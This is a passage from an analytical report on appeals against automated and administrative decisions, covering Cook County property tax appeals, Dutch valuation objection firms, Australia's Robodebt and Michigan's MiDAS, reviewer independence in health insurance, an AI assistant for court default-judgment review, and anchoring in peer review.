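These small differences compound. Multiplying the three averages gives an expected reduction of about 1.18% a year, and subtracting the differences before multiplying gives 1.01%. The gap of 0.17 percentage points is close to the 0.20 that Avenancio-León and Howard estimate directly. About half of this gap comes from filing less often.

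They then multiply 0.20 by 14 years, the median time that owners in the county keep a home, to get 2.8%. That would explain about half of the gap within neighbourhoods. However, the calculation assumes that each year's advantage lasts. If the assessor revalues every home every three years and ignores earlier appeals, much of the advantage should disappear each time. Avenancio-León and Howard find that the assessed value of the same home grows faster under a Black or Hispanic owner than under a white one, which suggests that some of the advantage lasted. The estimate is rough, and they call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

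### Why appeals left Chicago's gain intact

Until 2018, the county valued homes with a separate linear formula for each township, which pulled values towards the middle and overvalued cheap homes. To measure this, Liu estimates how the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes as homes get more expensive. In Chicago in 2020, the logarithm of that ratio fell by 0.43 each time the price rose by a factor of about 2.7 (one log point). The 2021 reassessment reduced this drop by 0.216, removing about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes relative to expensive ones.

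Liu illustrates the effect by comparing a $200,000 home with a $543,000 one. The reform cut the cheaper home's assessed value by 19.4% relative to the other's, which would save its owner about $660 a year if the whole change came from lowering her home's valuation. The evidence is good but less decisive than a sample of 176,567 sales might suggest, because the county has only three regions to compare. In the preferred test, the *p*-value is 0.03 with a control for neighbourhood racial composition and 0.08 without it.

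Appeals could have reversed this gain. Liu examined 3.7 million yearly records covering all residential properties from 2021 to 2024. Owners appealed to the Assessor in about 13% of them, and half of those who appealed got a lower value. Owners whose homes were assessed one log point higher were 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal. Among those who appealed, these owners were 23 points more likely to win, and their average reduction was 3 points larger.

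Among homes of similar assessed value, owners in entirely minority neighbourhoods were 5.4 percentage points less likely to appeal than owners in neighbourhoods with no Black or Hispanic residents. Those who did appeal were 12.4 percentage points less likely to use a professional agent. Overall, 62% of people who appealed used one.

Owners of expensive homes may deserve some of their advantage in appeals. Liu ranks homes by the model's own valuation, so a home that the model overvalues looks more expensive than it is, and its owner also has a better case for appeal.

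Yet in Liu's analysis, appeals barely change the reform's effect, which is 0.216 before any appeals, 0.219 after appeals to the Assessor, and 0.216 after the second stage. This is mostly because the reductions are small. Averaged over all homes, including those whose owners never appealed, a home valued one log point higher gets a reduction only 0.86 percentage points larger, far below the 19.4% in the illustration. Among the homes sold, appeals changed about 15% of the values and lowered the average value by 1.2%.

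Appeals also favoured expensive homes before the 2021 reform. Liu measures the change in slope, so any advantage that appeals gave expensive homes both before and after the reform cancels out. Appeals can therefore favour expensive homes every year without undoing the model's improvement.

Differences in method may explain why Liu's results on race seem to contradict those of Avenancio-León and Howard. Avenancio-León and Howard compared individuals within small areas under the older valuation systems, counting only the Assessor's decisions, and found that Black owners were less likely to win than their white neighbours. Liu compared neighbourhoods under the new model, holding assessed value constant and counting reductions at both stages, and found that people who appealed in entirely minority neighbourhoods were 7.7 points more likely to win and got larger reductions. Both results can be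 true, because a Black owner can do worse than the white owner next door even if their whole neighbourhood does better than a richer one.

Liu suggests that owners in minority neighbourhoods may appeal mainly when the over-assessment is obvious. If so, their higher success rate reflects selection, and owners with good but less obvious cases are not appealing.

The two studies also define the racial gap differently. Liu compares Chicago homes with the same sale price and finds that assessed values in 2020 were lower in minority neighbourhoods. Avenancio-León and Howard avoid comparing homes by price, because segregation may have lowered prices in those neighbourhoods. Minority owners tend to have cheaper homes, which assessors tend to overvalue, so they can be overcharged on average even if their homes are assessed no higher than other homes of the same price.

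### What businesses win from the Board of Review

Appeals by homeowners move much less money than appeals by businesses. *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System*, a report by the Cook County treasurer (Pappas, 2025), estimated what tax bills would have been from 2021 to 2023 without appeals. Businesses won reductions of $25.5 billion in assessed value, and homeowners won $2.8 billion. Because of appeals, businesses paid about $3.3 billion less in tax and homeowners paid $1.9 billion more, an increase of 6.9%.

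The increase was 9.8% in areas where household incomes were below $50,000 and 5.2% where they were above $150,000. Homeowners in the poorest areas appealed about 11% of the time, compared with 46% in the richest. In one part of Gage Park, a largely Latino area of Chicago, 5.2% of homeowners contested their 2021 valuations, and bills rose by 22.8%. In part of the much richer North Center, more than 60% contested theirs, and bills rose by 14.4%.

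More than two-thirds of the business reductions came from the Board of Review, which hears appeals after the Assessor has finished. Three elected commissioners run the Board, according to WTTW News' *Appeals Filed by Cook County Businesses Added $2B to Homeowners’ Property Tax*. The Real Deal (2025) reports that the Board cut commercial values by 17% and residential values by 1% after Chicago's 2024 reassessment.

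The Board may raise values as well as lower them. According to Cook County's *Board of Review* page, a taxing district such as a school district may also ask for a review, so a party with a stake in the valuation can object when it is too low. But the Board almost never raises the value of a home. Liu finds that the Board set a higher value than the Assessor for 0.01% of residential properties, while it lowered the values of 36% of those whose owners had already appealed to the Assessor.

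The Cook County Board of Review (2023) argued that commercial reductions don't necessarily raise homeowners' bills. Many commercial buildings are in special districts that keep part of the property tax for themselves, so a reduction there mostly costs the district. The Board said 37% of its 2021 reductions were of this kind. But Pappas accounts for this by excluding about $1.4 billion of the businesses' savings from the amount that moved to homeowners.

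It is harder to tell how much of the $1.9 billion homeowners should have been paying anyway. The Assessor had raised business valuations sharply, and if some were too high, homeowners' bills would have been too low without appeals. *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms*, published by the Cook County Assessor's Office, cites a study suggesting that commercial properties are undervalued after the Board's review. The office is the Board's main critic, so its account alone is not enough to settle the question.

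The Assessor has since built a team to defend large commercial valuations at Board hearings. *Assessor’s Office Defends Higher Data Center Assessments at Appeal Hearings* (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2026) reports that several data centres and other large properties won only minor reductions in the 2025 cycle. In the northern suburbs, homes' share of total assessed value rose from 66% before the 2025 reassessment to 68% after appeals, compared with a rise from 63% to 67% in 2022 (Cook County Assessor's Office, *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment*). Reviewers may well grant smaller reductions when someone argues against the appeal, but the local property market and the initial valuations also changed between the two cycles.

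### Donations from the lawyers who appeal

In Cook County, Illinois, tax lawyers help fund the election campaigns of the commissioners who decide their clients' appeals. *Cook County Board of Review in Need of Review* (ChicagoTalks, 2014) reports an Illinois News Network analysis that found most contributions to the three commissioners came from lawyers who argued before the Board or developers who brought appeals. A decade later, *Cook County tax official's campaign donations raise eyebrows* (The Real Deal, 2024), citing the Chicago Tribune, reported that Commissioner Larry Rogers Jr. received $135,000 in one year from professionals linked to property tax appeals.

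Rogers told reporters that he was careful to stay within the county's ethics limits and that suggestions he had improperly helped anyone were baseless (WBEZ's *Longtime Cook County tax appeal commissioner faces a big-money push*). Another commissioner, Samantha Steele, said during her 2026 campaign that she refused donations from property tax lawyers and that her opponent had accepted thousands of dollars from them (The Real Deal, 2026).

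The donations show that commissioners rely on money from people with business before them, but not that the money changed any decision. None of these reports compares reductions on similar properties represented by donors and non-donors, which would be needed to test for an effect. Lawyers also have reason to support a commissioner who already shares their view of property values. They appeal regularly and know how much they gain from a sympathetic commissioner, while a homeowner who pays an extra $200 because of other people's appeals may never learn why.

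### Agents who appeal in bulk

How an agent is paid affects which homes are worth her time. At Chicago's effective tax rate of 1.69%, a 9% reduction saves $304 in the first year on a $200,000 home and $1,521 on a $1 million one. If she keeps a third of that saving, she earns about $101 from the first home and $507 from the second, perhaps for the same work. Liu's data don't clearly show that agents favor expensive homes. Among people who appealed, those with more expensive homes were not more likely to have an agent by a statistically significant margin. Agents may still influence which owners appeal in the first place.

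In the Netherlands, firms made a business of contesting home valuations, known as WOZ values, without charging owners or taking a share of their savings. If a firm won, the municipality paid a standard contribution to legal costs, which the owner passed on to the firm. Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2023), the government's explanatory memorandum to a reform bill, compares this to a lottery in which no ticket loses. The owner's cost of appealing in the earlier formula was close to zero.

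In a case of average difficulty, a firm could collect €296 for filing a successful objection and another €296 for attending a hearing. Researchers at the University of Groningen estimated that the work took at most two hours in total, and that hearings often took less than five minutes per property. Firms could generate many arguments automatically or add a detail, such as the name of a noisy road, to a standard text. If two hours of work cost a firm €100, an objection that could bring in €592 was worth filing with a 17% chance of success.

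Going to court could earn a firm another €1,674, so it could gain by holding back evidence until a later stage, or by continuing on procedural grounds after the two sides had agreed on the value. The memorandum identifies both as risks. But because the payment didn't depend on the tax saved, a firm had as much reason to take on a small flat as a villa, which is an advantage over an agent who takes a percentage.

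VNG's *WOZ-bezwaar* (2024), a letter from the Dutch municipalities' association, reports that objections filed by no-cure-no-pay firms grew from 99,000 to 265,000, and that the firms received about €20 million in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, the courts spent an average of about €8 million a year on no-cure-no-pay cases, including disputes over car tax. This was about a quarter of their spending on tax cases, and people with other tax disputes waited longer for a ruling.

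New rules that took effect in January 2024 reduced the cost awards, set statutory compensation amounts for slow decisions and required authorities to pay both into the owner's own bank account, as the state secretary for finance, Van Rij (2024), told parliament. The share of contested valuations fell from 7.2% in 2023 to 3.9% in 2024, and objections filed by firms fell from 305,000 to 166,000, according to Gemeente.nu (2024). Objections had risen unusually fast in 2023, so some of the fall might have happened without the new rules.

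The firms also fought the lower payments in court. In July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside an existing lower rate for objections in tax cases, €310 per step instead of €624, because it might be discriminatory (Polak (2024), in *HR*). It later accepted the new reduction for home valuation and car tax cases, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer. But it also held that a firm charging a fixed entry fee of €750 was not working on a no-cure-no-pay basis and could justify a higher award (*FED 2025/109* (2025), a case note). A firm could earn more per case by charging such a fee, but few owners would risk €750 to contest an ordinary home valuation.

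Some members of the Dutch lower house had asked why the government wasn't doing more to improve the valuations themselves, which a study by the justice ministry's research centre had identified as the core of the problem. The fall in objections saved public money with little harm to homeowners if the firms were mostly bringing weak cases, but more errors may now go uncorrected if many of the valuations were wrong.

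## Case reports from automated benefit systems

Appeal statistics seldom show what an organisation does after it loses. An investigator who studies one system through internal emails, legal advice and sworn evidence can sometimes explain why a long run of defeats changed nothing, but can't establish how common the problem is. Governments hold inquiries into systems that have already failed badly, so an agency that loses two appeals, finds the fault and fixes it is unlikely to face one.

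Australia's government used the Robodebt scheme, and Michigan's used an unemployment fraud system called MiDAS, to accuse people of taking money they weren't owed. Both left it to the accused to appeal. The Australian evidence is stronger because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) could compel witnesses and documents, whereas the Michigan evidence comes from audits, agency statements and press reports that don't always agree.

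### Debts made by averaging

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015 the government compared the earnings that people had reported with the annual figures their employers had given the tax office. If the two didn't match, the software asked the person to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or her explanation didn't satisfy the department, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and treated the result as her income in each fortnight. (Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme, and "the department" here covers both.)

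Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her employer's record shows $13,000 for the year, which averages $500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400, the software calculates that she was overpaid $50 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $650. The department also added a 10% recovery fee, because it assumed that any overpayment was the recipient's fault. Her bill comes to $715, although she was paid the correct amount.

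The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. An in-house lawyer had also warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department had previously used averaging only rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income was steady, but two officials who designed the scheme said that the department had "always" used it. The commission found no evidence that either official knew at the time that the new use was unlawful.

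The biggest change was in scale. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, posted by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, reports 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years in the first round. Compliance officers had previously examined about 20,000 files for each year, choosing those most likely to contain a real debt.

Michigan's MiDAS software made a similar mistake by spreading quarterly earnings evenly across weeks. If a man earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost his job, the software assigned him $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so he seemed to have claimed unemployment benefits while working. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the findings the agency had reversed by then to this practice, which the US Department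 of Labor later disallowed. MiDAS also had a data import fault, so it often accused people based on incomplete information, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

### Proving a negative, sometimes too late

Under the old Australian practice, an officer who suspected an overpayment could use legal powers to get pay records from the employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find these records themselves, for periods up to five years earlier, although nobody had told them to keep the records. If they couldn't, the department relied on their averaged income, so its own lack of evidence counted against them.

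In Michigan's later review, by contrast, the agency reversed any finding based on quarterly averages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which it said employers were often reluctant to do. Some of the reversals may therefore involve people who had worked while claiming benefits. The fraud findings against them were still wrong, because the agency couldn't prove fraud, but the reversals don't establish that everyone was innocent.

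Many people in Michigan had trouble appealing fraud findings. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the unemployment agency had failed in 2014 to give proper notice to people accused of fraud, so they couldn't appeal in time. The auditor also told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In the agency's records, a claimant who missed the deadline because she never received proper notice would look the same as one who accepted the finding.

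Australian recipients usually received a letter before they were given a debt. In one version of the scheme, about 48% of those who received a first letter ended up with no debt, so a mismatch between the two sets of figures was poor evidence that someone owed money.

Disputing a debt also took longer than many people could wait. The department gave current recipients 28 days to arrange repayment before it began taking money from their benefits, and it could seize former recipients' tax refunds. By comparison, *Learning from merits review* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2024) reports that tribunal cases about the agency that now runs the payments took a median of 16 weeks in 2023–24. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency stop recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly authorises recovery. In Michigan, many people with valid claims had to pay money back,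 and people who had recently lost their jobs could face fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to Bridge Michigan.

### How often the accusations were wrong

Australians could take a disputed debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that decides cases afresh. The commission counted 431 first-tier tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the use of averaging to establish a debt, and about 114 that accepted it, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a judge's speech about the reforms that followed (Kyrou, 2024). The commissioner pointed out that the 114 were made without considering the law that might make averaging unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

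That makes about 545 decisions, or one for every 700 of the roughly 381,000 people whom the government eventually repaid. The count understates how many people objected, since it leaves out those who stopped after the department's internal review and those whose tribunal cases were decided on other grounds. Even so, very few people received an independent ruling on the method used to calculate their debt.

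Published error rates for Michigan range from 44% to 93%, largely because they describe different groups of cases. Associated Press (2017) reports the result of a state review of findings made by the computer system. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* gives later estimates for findings made with and without human involvement.

| Fraud findings examined | Share found wrong or reversed | Reported by |
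|---|---|---|
| Those people had appealed | 92% | Open Minds |
| Some made by the computer system, reviewed in 2016 | 93% | Associated Press |
| 40,195 made by the algorithm, 2013–2015 | About 85% | Psyche |
| Those made by staff working with MiDAS | About 44% | Psyche |
| 14,454 reviewed by May 2017, out of 28,000 | 47.5% | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |

The overturn rate of 92% was close to the estimated error rates of 85% to 93% for the computer's findings, even though people chose whether to appeal. When nearly every accusation is wrong, the people who appeal can't have much better cases than the people who don't.

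Involving staff seems to have roughly halved the error rate, but the agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, so the cases may also have differed. Even 44% is far too high for accusations of fraud. If staff worked from the same averaged wages as the software, they had little chance of noticing that the wages were wrong. The 47.5% in the last row is close enough to 44% to suggest that the two figures cover much the same cases.

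Australia's online process worked so badly that the department also brought in large numbers of temporary and agency staff to deal with enquiries, but this didn't remove the fault. In the three financial years from 2017–18, the department still used averaging in between 52% and 66% of the debts it calculated. A whistle-blower claimed in January 2017 that officers couldn't check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. The department called the claims incorrect, although it had recognised that it needed to add a manual check.

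### Rulings the department neither challenged nor followed

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, heard a case about a debt calculated by averaging. He ordered the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department didn't attend, and sent written arguments that skipped two of the questions and didn't discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt, and ruled the same way four more times that year.

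The department could have asked for a second fresh review at the tribunal's upper tier, where both sides must appear and the tribunal usually publishes its decisions. According to Kyrou, it never did so after an adverse ruling. It cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases and kept using averaging in others, on the basis that some tribunal members had accepted the method.

The department's lawyers said it did not appeal because the rulings contained no error of law. This is hard to make sense of, because if Carney made no legal error, averaging was unlawful and the department should have stopped using it. If he did make one, the department had grounds for an appeal. The manager in charge of appeals accepted at the commission that leaving his ruling unchallenged amounted to admitting it was correct. In 2018, the department's chief lawyer told its new head that there had been no error,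 because a decision-maker may rely on the "best available evidence" and recipients had been able to update their information. The commission replied that the best available evidence must still be good enough to support the decision.

In at least one case, there is direct evidence of another reason. Kyrou quotes a May 2018 recommendation not to pursue a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The recommendation shows that someone in the department saw publicity as a reason not to challenge a ruling, but it doesn't show that the same reason applied to the other 430 rulings.

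Neglect could explain many of those. The commission found that neither department had a system for studying tribunal decisions, and that the head of the department wasn't told about the adverse ones. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the appeals manager admitted she had never read Carney's ruling. But in an email shown to the commission, a colleague of hers worried that leaving a "zero-debt" ruling unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box", according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023).

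The commission drew some conclusions about motive. For example, it inferred that the chief lawyer failed to warn executives about the scheme's legal weakness in 2017 because she knew they didn't want to hear it. It declined to infer that the government had let Carney's appointment lapse that September to prevent scrutiny. Some material on individuals remains secret. In a March 2026 statement, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, the Australian MP Chaney (2026) was still asking the government to release a sealed chapter of the commission's report.

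Secrecy helped the department, whether or not anyone planned it. The tribunal didn't publish first-tier decisions, so recipients couldn't find out that others had won with the same argument, and the department didn't tell them or the tribunal. The commission thought this allowed the scheme to continue. Galanter's repeat players settle cases to avoid a bad precedent, but the department didn't need to, because its losses set no precedent and hardly anyone heard of them.

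Losing these cases also cost the department little. The government later repaid $746 million that it had collected, or about $1,960 per person. At that average, losing 431 cases would have cost roughly $840,000. People who go to a tribunal may well have larger debts than most, but even if theirs were ten times the average, the department would have given up only about 1% of the $746 million.

Michigan's agency also had a financial reason to leave its system alone. According to Psyche, the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million after it adopted MiDAS, because the state imposes heavy penalties for unemployment fraud. The published accounts include nothing like the Australian emails, so the money is evidence only of an incentive.

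### What ended the two schemes

Several people tried to stop Robodebt from outside the appeals process. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in early 2017, but officials withheld the 2014 legal advice and assured him that the scheme was lawful. After Carney left the tribunal, he published an article attacking averaging. The article helped prompt officials to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz, which found in an August 2018 draft that the method was impermissible. The officials never had the advice finalised, and the department kept raising debts for more than a year. The commission also knew of several people who had died by suicide after receiving alleged debts, and it found that their deaths may have led to reviews of their own cases but not of the scheme.

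In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where the department could not keep a defeat private. The department recalculated her debt five days after she filed. Recalculation can satisfy one person while leaving everyone else's debt in place, but this time the litigation continued. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. A class action was settled in November 2020, on the day set for trial. Besides the $746 million in repayments, the government wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

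It is less clear why Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings. The agency ended them in August 2015, after local reporters had begun exposing wrongful accusations and before the auditor published the findings on appeals and notices. When the state's 2016 review found how often MiDAS had been wrong, Congressman Sander Levin demanded that the agency recheck every automated finding, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports. By August 2017 the agency had finished its review and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The refunds reached people who had never appealed, because the agency reopened the cases itself.

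The two systems broke down at different points. Many people in Michigan lost their chance to appeal because of bad notices, and better notices would probably have led to so many successful appeals that the agency would have found them hard to ignore. In Australia, hundreds of people got through every stage and won, and better notices alone might only have led to more private wins.

Australia has since tried to give such victories more effect beyond the individual case. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024 and must publish any decision its president considers legally significant. It can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and its president must tell ministers about faults that recur across cases. A senior panel can also issue guidance most members must consider in similar cases. Kyrou thinks these changes together would have exposed Robodebt by 2017, though he notes that an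 agency could still avoid a panel ruling by settling the case.

In August 2024, a public ruling by the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated debts affected by income apportionment, a way of spreading earnings over time. In October, the department announced that it would review the debts under its own interpretation of the law rather than the tribunal's.

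## Whether the reviewer is independent, and what difference it makes

Australia's tribunal was separate from the department, and its members ruled against income averaging hundreds of times. Robodebt continued because the department could ignore those rulings, but reviewers with closer ties to the department might never have made them. A reviewer can be tied to the first decision in three ways, and each distorts the results differently.

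A reviewer may have ties to the organisation whose decision she reviews. If the insurer employs the person who rereads the Colorado householder's claim, or picks and pays her firm, she has a reason to uphold refusals that save the insurer money. She may be more willing to reverse refusals that could end in court, so people with small claims, who are less likely to sue, would do worst. Money can also bias a reviewer towards the appellant, which is the worry about tax lawyers' donations to Cook County's Board of Review.

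A reviewer may also depend on the software. If she sees its answer before she reads the file, she is likely to repeat some of its mistakes. She would uphold some wrongful refusals and approve some wrongful payments. Her overturn rate would be low, which would make the software look more accurate than it is.

A reviewer may also lack independence from whoever reviewed the case before. If the clerk who confirmed a refusal also hears the appeal, she may defend her earlier judgement or adjust it too little when new evidence arrives. A colleague who starts by reading the clerk's notes may be biased in the same way, but less strongly.

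A reviewer can have one of these ties without the others. A doctor at an outside firm might read a summary from the insurer's software before the patient's records, while a manager employed by the insurer might read the whole file without looking at the software's answer.

### Inside and outside the insurer

American patients usually appeal to their insurer first and can often take the dispute to an outside reviewer if they lose. According to KFF, insurers reversed 81% of appealed prior authorisation denials in Medicare Advantage in 2024, but only 34% of appealed claim denials in Marketplace plans.

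California's Department of Managed Health Care arranges independent medical reviews for patients whose health plans have refused treatment, usually after the patients have appealed to the plan. The department reports that about seven in ten patients who sought a review in 2023 got the treatment. Outside review looks twice as generous as the insurers' own when compared with the Marketplace figure, but less generous when compared with the Medicare Advantage figure.

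Neither comparison is fair. California's count includes cases in which the plan reversed its denial after the patient applied, before any outside doctor ruled. California's reviews mostly concern whether treatment is medically justified, while many Marketplace denials concern paperwork. The patients and the plans also differ.

Even for a single insurer, the two rates would be hard to compare, because the internal reviewers change the mix of cases that reaches the outside reviewers. Suppose 1,000 patients appeal, 500 of whom were wrongly denied, and the outside reviewers reverse 90% of wrongful denials and 10% of correct ones.

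| Insurer's reviewers | Who goes on to outside review | Internal reversal rate | External reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the outside reviewers | Everyone who lost | 50% | 18% |
| As accurate as the outside reviewers | Mostly people with good cases | 50% | 63% |
| Reverse only 40% of wrongful denials | Everyone who lost | 25% | 42% |

In the top row, the insurer's internal reviewers have corrected 450 of the 500 wrongful denials, so the external reviewers see 50 good cases and 450 bad ones. In the middle row, 40 of the 50 patients with good cases continue to external review, but only 20 of the other 450 do. The internal reviewers are equally good in both rows, yet the external rate is far below the internal rate in the top row and above it in the middle row. In the bottom row, the internal reviewers are worse, but the gap between the two rates is barely larger than in the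 middle row.

Medicare Advantage is closest to the top row, because outside review of upheld denials is automatic. The patient's choice no longer affects which cases reach the outside reviewer, but the plan's own review still does, so a low reversal rate would not show that the outside reviewer is biased towards insurers.

A cleaner test would send the same random sample of appealed files to both independent and non-independent reviewers, with neither group knowing the other's answers. Any gap in reversal rates would reflect differences between the reviewers, not the cases, but it wouldn't show which group was right.

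### Who chooses and pays the outside reviewer

Many American employers that fund their own health plans also arrange the outside review of denied claims. In its guidance, the US Department of Labor tells these plans to contract with at least three reviewing organisations and to assign cases by rotation or another unbiased method, such as random selection. Plans may not reward a reviewing organisation for upholding their denials.

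Rotation stops a plan from sending its most doubtful denials to the reviewer most likely to uphold them, but the plan can still decide whose contract to renew. Suppose a review organisation earns $200,000 a year from a plan by handling 400 cases at $500 each. If reversing 20 borderline denials raised its chance of losing the contract by ten percentage points, those reversals would cost it $20,000 on average, or $1,000 each, which is twice the fee. The organisation can work this out without the plan saying anything.

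A flat fee per case also rewards haste. If the fee is $500 and a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, the organisation makes $300 on a file that takes her one hour and $100 on one that takes two. Hasty reading need not favour either side, but it will probably hurt a patient whose best evidence is on page 90 more than an insurer whose reasons are on page one.

Reviewers can also have an incentive to favour the person who appeals. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users choose which certified body hears their dispute, mostly at the platform's expense. A body that wants more cases therefore has some reason to be known for siding with users, though high overturn rates alone don't prove that any body favours them.

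California's arrangement avoids much of this. The state selects the reviewing organisation and the health plans pay for the reviews, so neither side in a dispute can reward the organisation with more work. Who pays for a review probably matters less than who can send later cases to a different reviewer.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

When a defendant does not respond, a court can issue a default judgment, which normally gives the plaintiff what it asked for. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Court staff therefore have to find faults in the creditor's papers without an opponent to point them out, and they spend about four minutes on each case.

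Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys old debts. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10% the court should have awarded less, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first.

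They then built an assistant for reviewers. It finds the relevant pages, copies out passages and checks that each passage appears in the file. It recommends a finding on each legal requirement and links the recommendation to the passages so that the reviewer can check it.

Researchers tested the assistant by training 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly giving some of them access to it. Each student reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with a limit of ten minutes per case. If a student ran out of time, the website recorded the requirements they had not reached as satisfied.

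Students without the assistant judged about 88% of requirements correctly, and students with it about 94%, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. Students with the assistant also spent 26% less time on each requirement. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. For example, accuracy on the date of the last payment rose from 78% to 88%.

When students said that the creditor had failed to prove the amount owed at the time the lender wrote off the debt, they were right 57% of the time with the assistant and only 30% of the time without it. This suggests that the assistant didn't simply make them reject more cases. The evidence on the worst defects is thin, because there were only 11 chances to catch one. Students caught 8 without the assistant and 9 with it.

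Students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but followed some, including in cases that students working alone got right. This happened across the requirements, but in only a few cases for each. The correct recommendations helped more than the wrong ones hurt.

The software alone would have been right about 93% of the time, averaged over the seven requirements. Students who used it did about one point better than that, a difference that could be due to chance, and five points better than students working without it. If the software is more accurate than the reviewer, a reviewer who never sees its answer will make more mistakes. Her mistakes will also be different, which helps in measuring how often the software is wrong.

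These results are much more encouraging than those for the radiologists described earlier, whose accuracy fell significantly when the software misled them. The passages may explain part of the difference. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people rely less on bad advice when an explanation gives them evidence to check, and more when the explanation merely sounds reasonable. A student can check a date against a highlighted line in a contract more easily than a radiologist can check a suspicious shadow.

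No group in the experiment recorded its own answers before seeing the assistant's, so we can't tell whether that order would have prevented the errors. The students were also new to the task, had more than twice the court staff's usual time and used the assistant for only one session. Staff who have found the assistant right for months may stop opening the passages. Worledge and colleagues, who built the assistant, plan a year-long study at the court.

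An appeal also differs in an important way because a reviewer at the householder's insurer would be overruling a decision that her employer had already sent out. The assistant was checking a creditor's papers and had not yet decided anything, so a student who disagreed with it had no decision to reverse.

### Changing one's own first judgement

In psychology, anchoring is the tendency to start from an initial figure and adjust it too little. If reviewers anchor, appealing to the same reviewer will correct fewer errors than appealing to a new one, even if the original reviewer is honest and has no stake in the result.

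*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reviewers stay anchored to their first scores. In the experiment, 108 computer science researchers each reviewed a fake paper. One group saw an animated main graph that showed a large improvement. For the other group, the animation was frozen on its first frame, which showed almost no improvement. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their scores.

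| | First score, frozen graph | Revised score | Score from people who saw the full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evidence for the paper's claims (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring. If people had anchored, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the group that saw the full graph from the start, but the two groups' scores ended up close together.

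The trial was too small to rule out anchoring. Reviewers' scores varied more than Liu and colleagues had expected when they chose the sample size. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the remaining gap of 0.13 points in the overall score has a margin of error of nearly 0.6 points either way. The frozen graph had lowered the first scores by only about 0.5 points, so even complete anchoring would fit the data. The result for the evidence score, which the graph affected most directly, is more informative because people who revised it caught up fully and the statistical range leaves less room for a large effect.

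Nearly three-quarters of the people who saw the frozen graph left their overall score unchanged. Yet the revised scores were close to those of people who had never seen the faulty version, so the unchanged scores alone don't show that reviewers were stubborn. Similarly, a reviewer who seldom changes her mind on appeal may be anchored, or the arguments she hears may not matter much.

The peer reviewers had an easier task than a clerk who hears an appeal against her own decision. A technical fault had misled them, so they could change their scores without admitting a mistake. Nobody watched them do it, and no employer lost money. The new evidence was also clear and came from the experimenter, whereas a claimant who presents new evidence has an interest in winning.

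The trial and the court simulation also test different things. The law students saw a machine's opinion before forming their own, while the peer reviewers revisited their own opinions. Someone might be good at catching a machine's errors but poor at admitting her own, or the reverse, so a good result in one setting can't replace evidence from the other.

### Human review in name only

An organisation can have people review every decision without the review making any difference. Uber drivers argued that this had happened to them when Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the company told the court that its software only raised a signal, which a specialised team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

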